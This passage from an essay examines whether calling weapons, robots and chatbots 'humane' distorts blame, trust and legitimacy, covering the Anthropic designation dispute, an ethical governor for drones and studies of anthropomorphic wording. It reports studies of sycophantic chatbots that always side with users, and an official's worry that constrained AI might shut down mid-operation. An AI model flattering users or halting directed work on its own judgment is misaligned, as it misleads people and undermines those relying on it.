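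Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. In August the district court in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, a worry that an ethical governor would also raise.

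The district court found that Anthropic's restriction on autonomous warfare was only a contract term, and that the company could neither enforce it technically nor see directly how the military used its models. The restriction was therefore not a governor. It limited what people were allowed to do with Claude, which Sharkey would call operational morality. The directive's phrase could not have settled the matter for either side, because a commander who studied the evidence and decided to trust a model with a lethal mission would arguably have exercised human judgment. Anthropic's objection was that, for now, this judgment would be mistaken.

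## What is lost, and gained, by calling machines humane

If Sharkey's Trojan horse argument is right, people who call a robot humane will misjudge what it can do and who is responsible for it. Psychologists can test such predictions by describing the same system to different people in different words and comparing their answers. No published experiment seems to have used the word "humane", but several have used words close to it.

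### Responsibility

If a newspaper blames a crash on a self-driving car's "poor judgment", readers may pay less attention to the company that built the car. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* gives a similar example, and Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, argues that humanising AI makes it easier for its creators to dodge responsibility. Praise could have the same effect. If people say that a robot chose to spare a wounded man, it is harder for them to object when a general says that it chose to bomb a wedding. Petersen (2025) found that describing an AI as the one acting can make it seem more responsible for both good and bad outcomes.

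When people hold a machine more responsible, they do not always hold everyone behind it less responsible. In 2018 Christie's sold a computer-generated portrait for $432,500 and told the public that an artificial intelligence had created it. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) described the making of such pictures to two groups, calling the AI a tool in one version and an artist in the other. People who read about an AI artist gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had written the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist who had used it. If people judge weapons in the same way, calling a drone humane might move blame from the commander to the manufacturer.

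Later experiments have found less. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) told 122 students about "Dr. A.I.", a fictional chatbot whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. One version described the chatbot as an agent that "made an error", and the other described it as the company's instrument. On a scale from 1 to 100, students rated the company's responsibility at an average of 72 in the agent version and 69 in the instrument version. The AI's averages were 50 and 49. Petersen and Almor report that, in statistical models suited to unevenly spread ratings, the agent wording reduced the company's responsibility and increased the AI's among students with little experience of AI. But this is weak evidence for the prediction, because the averages barely differ and the company's was slightly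 higher in the agent version, not lower.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, giving 718 Americans several pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read about "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, everyone ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms. The evidence favoured the hypothesis that wording had no effect on any of the three rankings.

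This result is less conclusive than it looks. Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people articles about AI catastrophes, to check that reading could change opinions. These readers came to think worse of AI's effect on society and of safety testing, but they ranked users and developers much as before. Perhaps no short text would have changed those rankings, whatever its wording.

The way researchers ask about blame also affects the results. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, Joo found that people who saw a mind in an AI blamed the company less when they had to divide blame among the parties, but not when they rated each party separately. So part of the apparent drop in the company's blame comes from making people split a fixed total.

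Juries in civil cases often have to divide fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to do this for accidents involving AI, and 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI. One juror assigned 65 per cent to an AI that had deleted a firm's data, and did not separately blame the company behind it because "it wasn't directly involved in the deletion". The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again.

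When the AI was removed, the victim's or the user's share of the blame rose in 73 per cent of the verdicts that had blamed the AI. Some increase is natural because the remaining shares have to add up to 100. But in 27 per cent, the victim or the user gained more than their proportionate share. For example, one juror had given the victim 10 per cent, the company that deployed the AI 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. Without the AI, the victim's share rose to 25 per cent and the user's to 45, while the company's fell to 30.

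Nguyen and colleagues did not vary the wording, and they found only a weak link between blaming the AI and seeing agency or feeling in the AI systems people use every day. People seem ready to blame software even when they don't see it as very humanlike, so giving up the word "humane" would not stop them.

### Trust

A commander who believes that a drone is humane may send it somewhere its test results do not justify. Some studies have looked for this kind of effect among consumers. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga and colleagues showed 954 people pairs of fictional products, one described in humanlike terms and the other plainly, and asked which they would trust. When people were choosing for themselves, they split almost evenly, picking the humanlike description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times.

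The product made more difference. People preferred humanlike descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants. For drones, the product in the study closest to a weapon, only 43 per cent of choices in the first survey favoured the humanlike description. In the second survey, which used a different kind of humanlike wording, choices about drones split almost evenly.

Dorsch and Deroy ran the closest test of a moral word's effect in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*. They gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then asked them about AI that assists drivers. The label didn't significantly change how much people blamed the AI or how confident they would be using it. But people who had read about trustworthy AI agreed more strongly that such systems "care about our well-being".

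Sharkey would call this a Trojan horse. But they had read in the guidelines that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms", so they may only have been repeating this. The belief did not make them more confident behind the wheel. Dorsch and Deroy conclude that developers would lose nothing by saying "reliable".

Words can also reduce trust. Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) describes experiments in which people were less willing to buy a product if its description mentioned AI.

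A change in trust may not change what people do. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about real quarrels, and the chatbot always took their side. A banner warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong slightly lowered their trust in it, but left them about as convinced that they were right and no more willing to make up. Similarly, an officer who learns to say "weapons disabler" instead of "guilt" might still approve targets at the rate Schwarz and Renic describe.

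All these participants were members of the public or students, and most read about a product for a few minutes. Sharkey worried about generals and legislators who hear the same words for years. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exposure might have effects their experiment could not detect. A better experiment would give officers identical test results for a weapon, call its software an "ethical governor" in one version and a "firing constraint" in the other, and ask where they would use it.

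### Legitimacy

People defended new weapons as humane long before robots existed. Richard Gatling wrote in 1877 that he had invented his rapid-fire gun so that one man could do the work of a hundred. He reasoned that armies would then be smaller and fewer soldiers would die in battle or of disease, but armies kept growing after they bought machine guns.

The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane made a more careful case for poison gas in *Callinicus* (1925). Haldane had fought in the First World War and breathed gas in experiments, and he considered a septic shell wound much worse. He pointed out that only about one in forty of the British soldiers injured by mustard gas died. He thought states that banned gas but kept shells were being sentimental.

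Haldane was using "humane" in the sense that applies to devices, and he had figures to support the comparison, but those figures came from soldiers with gas masks and field hospitals. In 1935 and 1936 Italian aircraft dropped mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and villagers, most of whom had neither. A weapon that is relatively humane against one enemy can be atrocious against another, and the word "humane" alone doesn't show which enemy is meant. The same would apply to a robot with an excellent record against submarines if an army then sent it into a city.

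Samuel Moyn, a historian and law professor at Yale, raises a different worry in *Humane* (2021), arguing that making a war cleaner can make it easier to continue. After 2001, many American critics concentrated on torture, detention and civilian deaths. The government responded to some of this criticism and increasingly replaced ground troops with drones and special forces. As the fighting became less shocking, the public had less reason to demand that it stop. Moyn traces the worry back to Tolstoy, whose Prince Andrei in *War and Peace* objects to taking prisoners because he thinks such courtesies encourage people to go to war. Moyn wants people to ask whether to fight as insistently as they ask how, without making wars crueler.

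But brutality doesn't reliably end wars either, as the Syrian civil war showed. Americans may also have tolerated long wars mainly because there was no draft and few Americans were dying. In that case, any remote weapon would have much the same effect, whatever people called it. Moyn's argument is most relevant when a government uses the word "humane" to answer people who object to the war itself. If someone asks why the country is still bombing a province, a minister who replies that the drones are humane hasn't answered the question.

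The anthropologist Lucy Suchman makes a related criticism of the word "accurate". In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, she argues that armies use accuracy to make their attacks seem legitimate, but conflate hitting the chosen target with choosing a legitimate one. In 2010 US forces killed 23 unarmed Afghans in Uruzgan province after a network of drone crews, analysts and ground troops had mistaken them for a threat, so better aim would not have saved them.

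Calling a weapon "humane" can hide the same confusion. A small warhead that kills one man instantly and hurts nobody else is humane by the standards for devices, but he may still be the wrong man. Suchman is right that better aim cannot fix this. Identifying people more accurately could, at least in principle, but she doubts that automating the analysis of surveillance data will achieve that. She warns that such systems rely on profiles of who looks dangerous, and so reproduce their users' assumptions. She also cites research by Lindsay, who worked on targeting for Navy special forces in Iraq and found that the targeting process served the forces' preference for raids and strikes.

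An earlier briefing for the Geneva talks, *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (Suchman, 2016), distinguishes software that meets its specification from software that works in the conditions where it is used. The published tests of the governor could show only that it met its specification, but a reader who sees "humane" will probably assume that it works in those conditions.

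### Care

With companion robots and chatbots, the alleged loss falls on the user. Robert Sparrow argued in 2002 that to benefit much from a robot pet, people have to deceive themselves about what it is. In 2006 he and Linda Sparrow extended the argument to the care of old people. They also feared that robots would reduce human contact, since even a floor-cleaning robot replaces a cleaner who might have stopped to chat.

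Sherry Turkle, who studies people and technology at MIT, worries more about lowered expectations. In *Alone Together* (2011), she describes an old woman, estranged from her son, who takes comfort in stroking and consoling a robotic seal called Paro. Turkle found the scene sad because the seal understood nothing the woman told it. She thinks people first accept such companions as better than nothing and later prefer them to people, who are more demanding.

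The claim about deception is only partly convincing. Besides the warning banners, Ibrahim and colleagues tested one that read "This chatbot is AI, not human". People who saw it felt just as understood and cared for as people who saw no banner. Their comfort did not seem to depend on mistaking the chatbot for a person, though some may still have believed that it cared. A resident with dementia might not be able to use such a banner, so the Sparrows' worry is more serious in a nursing home.

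The evidence on lowered expectations is mixed. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who regularly discussed personal matters with a flattering AI spent as much time with other people as those who used a neutral AI, but rated their satisfaction with real social interactions slightly lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. This is roughly what Turkle would expect. But a good friend does not always agree with you, and since both groups used an AI, the difference comes from the flattery.

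For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier continued use was associated with less time with people in person and slightly lower well-being. The chatbots may have displaced friends, or people having a bad year may have gone out less and talked to chatbots more.

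In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the chatbot had no significant effect on their social health or relationships. People who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their social lives, but the measure counted helpful and harmful effects alike. AI companions may also have benefits. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites a study by De Freitas and colleagues in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person.

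These experiments suggest that a machine affects its users mainly through how it behaves, so renaming it would not help them much, though none of the experiments reproduced the conditions of a care home that replaces its night staff with robots. What the machine is called matters more to the manager who buys it. If the brochure describes a robot as compassionate, the manager may conclude that residents who have one already have company.

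### What moral words are good for

Refusing to apply moral words to machines has drawbacks too. States are discussing autonomous weapons under a treaty that diplomats often call the Inhumane Weapons Convention. One of its protocols, from 1995, bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. People who called those lasers inhumane meant that the injury was too cruel to inflict even on an enemy, not that the lasers lacked compassion. A technical description of the beam would not have expressed that judgment.

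Armies also need to compare weapons, such as the bomb and the missile in the convoy example. They can do so with numbers, but somebody first has to decide what the numbers should measure. Anyone who asks whether Arkin's "carnage" variable measures how humane an attack is will want to separate casualties from damaged buildings.

A demand for compassion can likewise expose a gap in a technical standard. The governor obeys its prohibition on shooting the wounded, but it never requests a medic. An engineer who asks whether it treats the wounded compassionately will notice the omission and can add the requirement without having to call the result compassionate. McDermott objected to hopeful names for finished code, and his objection does not apply to requirements, which state what designers hope a system will do.

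Technical language is not neutral either. George Orwell complained in 1946 that governments bombed villages and called it pacification. A report that a system "neutralised" twelve "targets" attributes no feelings to the machine, but it makes it easy to forget that twelve people are dead. Sharkey could reply that we can condemn the killing and name the people who ordered it without describing the machine in moral terms. That is true of most condemnations, but less true when comparing weapons, because two equally careful commanders may get very different results from different weapons.

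### One sentence in several versions

Suppose a drone with a governor holds its fire when it finds a wounded enemy, and an officer writes, "The humane drone spared the wounded soldier." Some compromises would keep part of the praise:

| Wording | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| The humanely designed drone spared the wounded soldier. | Its designers did not try to limit suffering. |
| The army used the drone humanely, and it spared the wounded soldier. | The army showed no concern for suffering in how it used the drone. |
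| The drone spared the wounded soldier out of functional compassion. | Nothing in the drone responded to his suffering by trying to relieve it. |
| The drone held its fire because its software had classified the soldier as wounded. | The software had classified him as something else, or another rule had blocked the attack. |

Calling a machine "humanely designed" gives the credit to its engineers, who deserve some of it. But the phrase could describe their intentions or the results, and good intentions don't help if the perception software cannot recognise a wounded man. The trapping agreement avoids this ambiguity by stating which test a trap must pass, and a manufacturer could do the same for a drone.

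Sharkey would prefer "used humanely." The phrase also fits Suchman's view that autonomy belongs to arrangements of people and machines, not to either alone. It implies that someone used the drone, which makes it harder to shift blame from the commander to the machine. But it may give the commander too much credit, because if nobody knew the soldier was there, nobody showed him any particular consideration.

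The governor does not have "functional compassion", but a later machine might if it noticed the soldier's suffering and kept trying to get him help. Even then, people would probably drop the word "functional". Georgia Tech advertised robots with "a humane touch" despite the footnote about "guilt".

The last version is the easiest to check, because the governor reports which rule blocked an attack. That version contains no praise, but the officer can add that sparing the man was humane. This applies "humane" to the man's treatment, as the Geneva Conventions do, and leaves open whether the word also applies to the drone.
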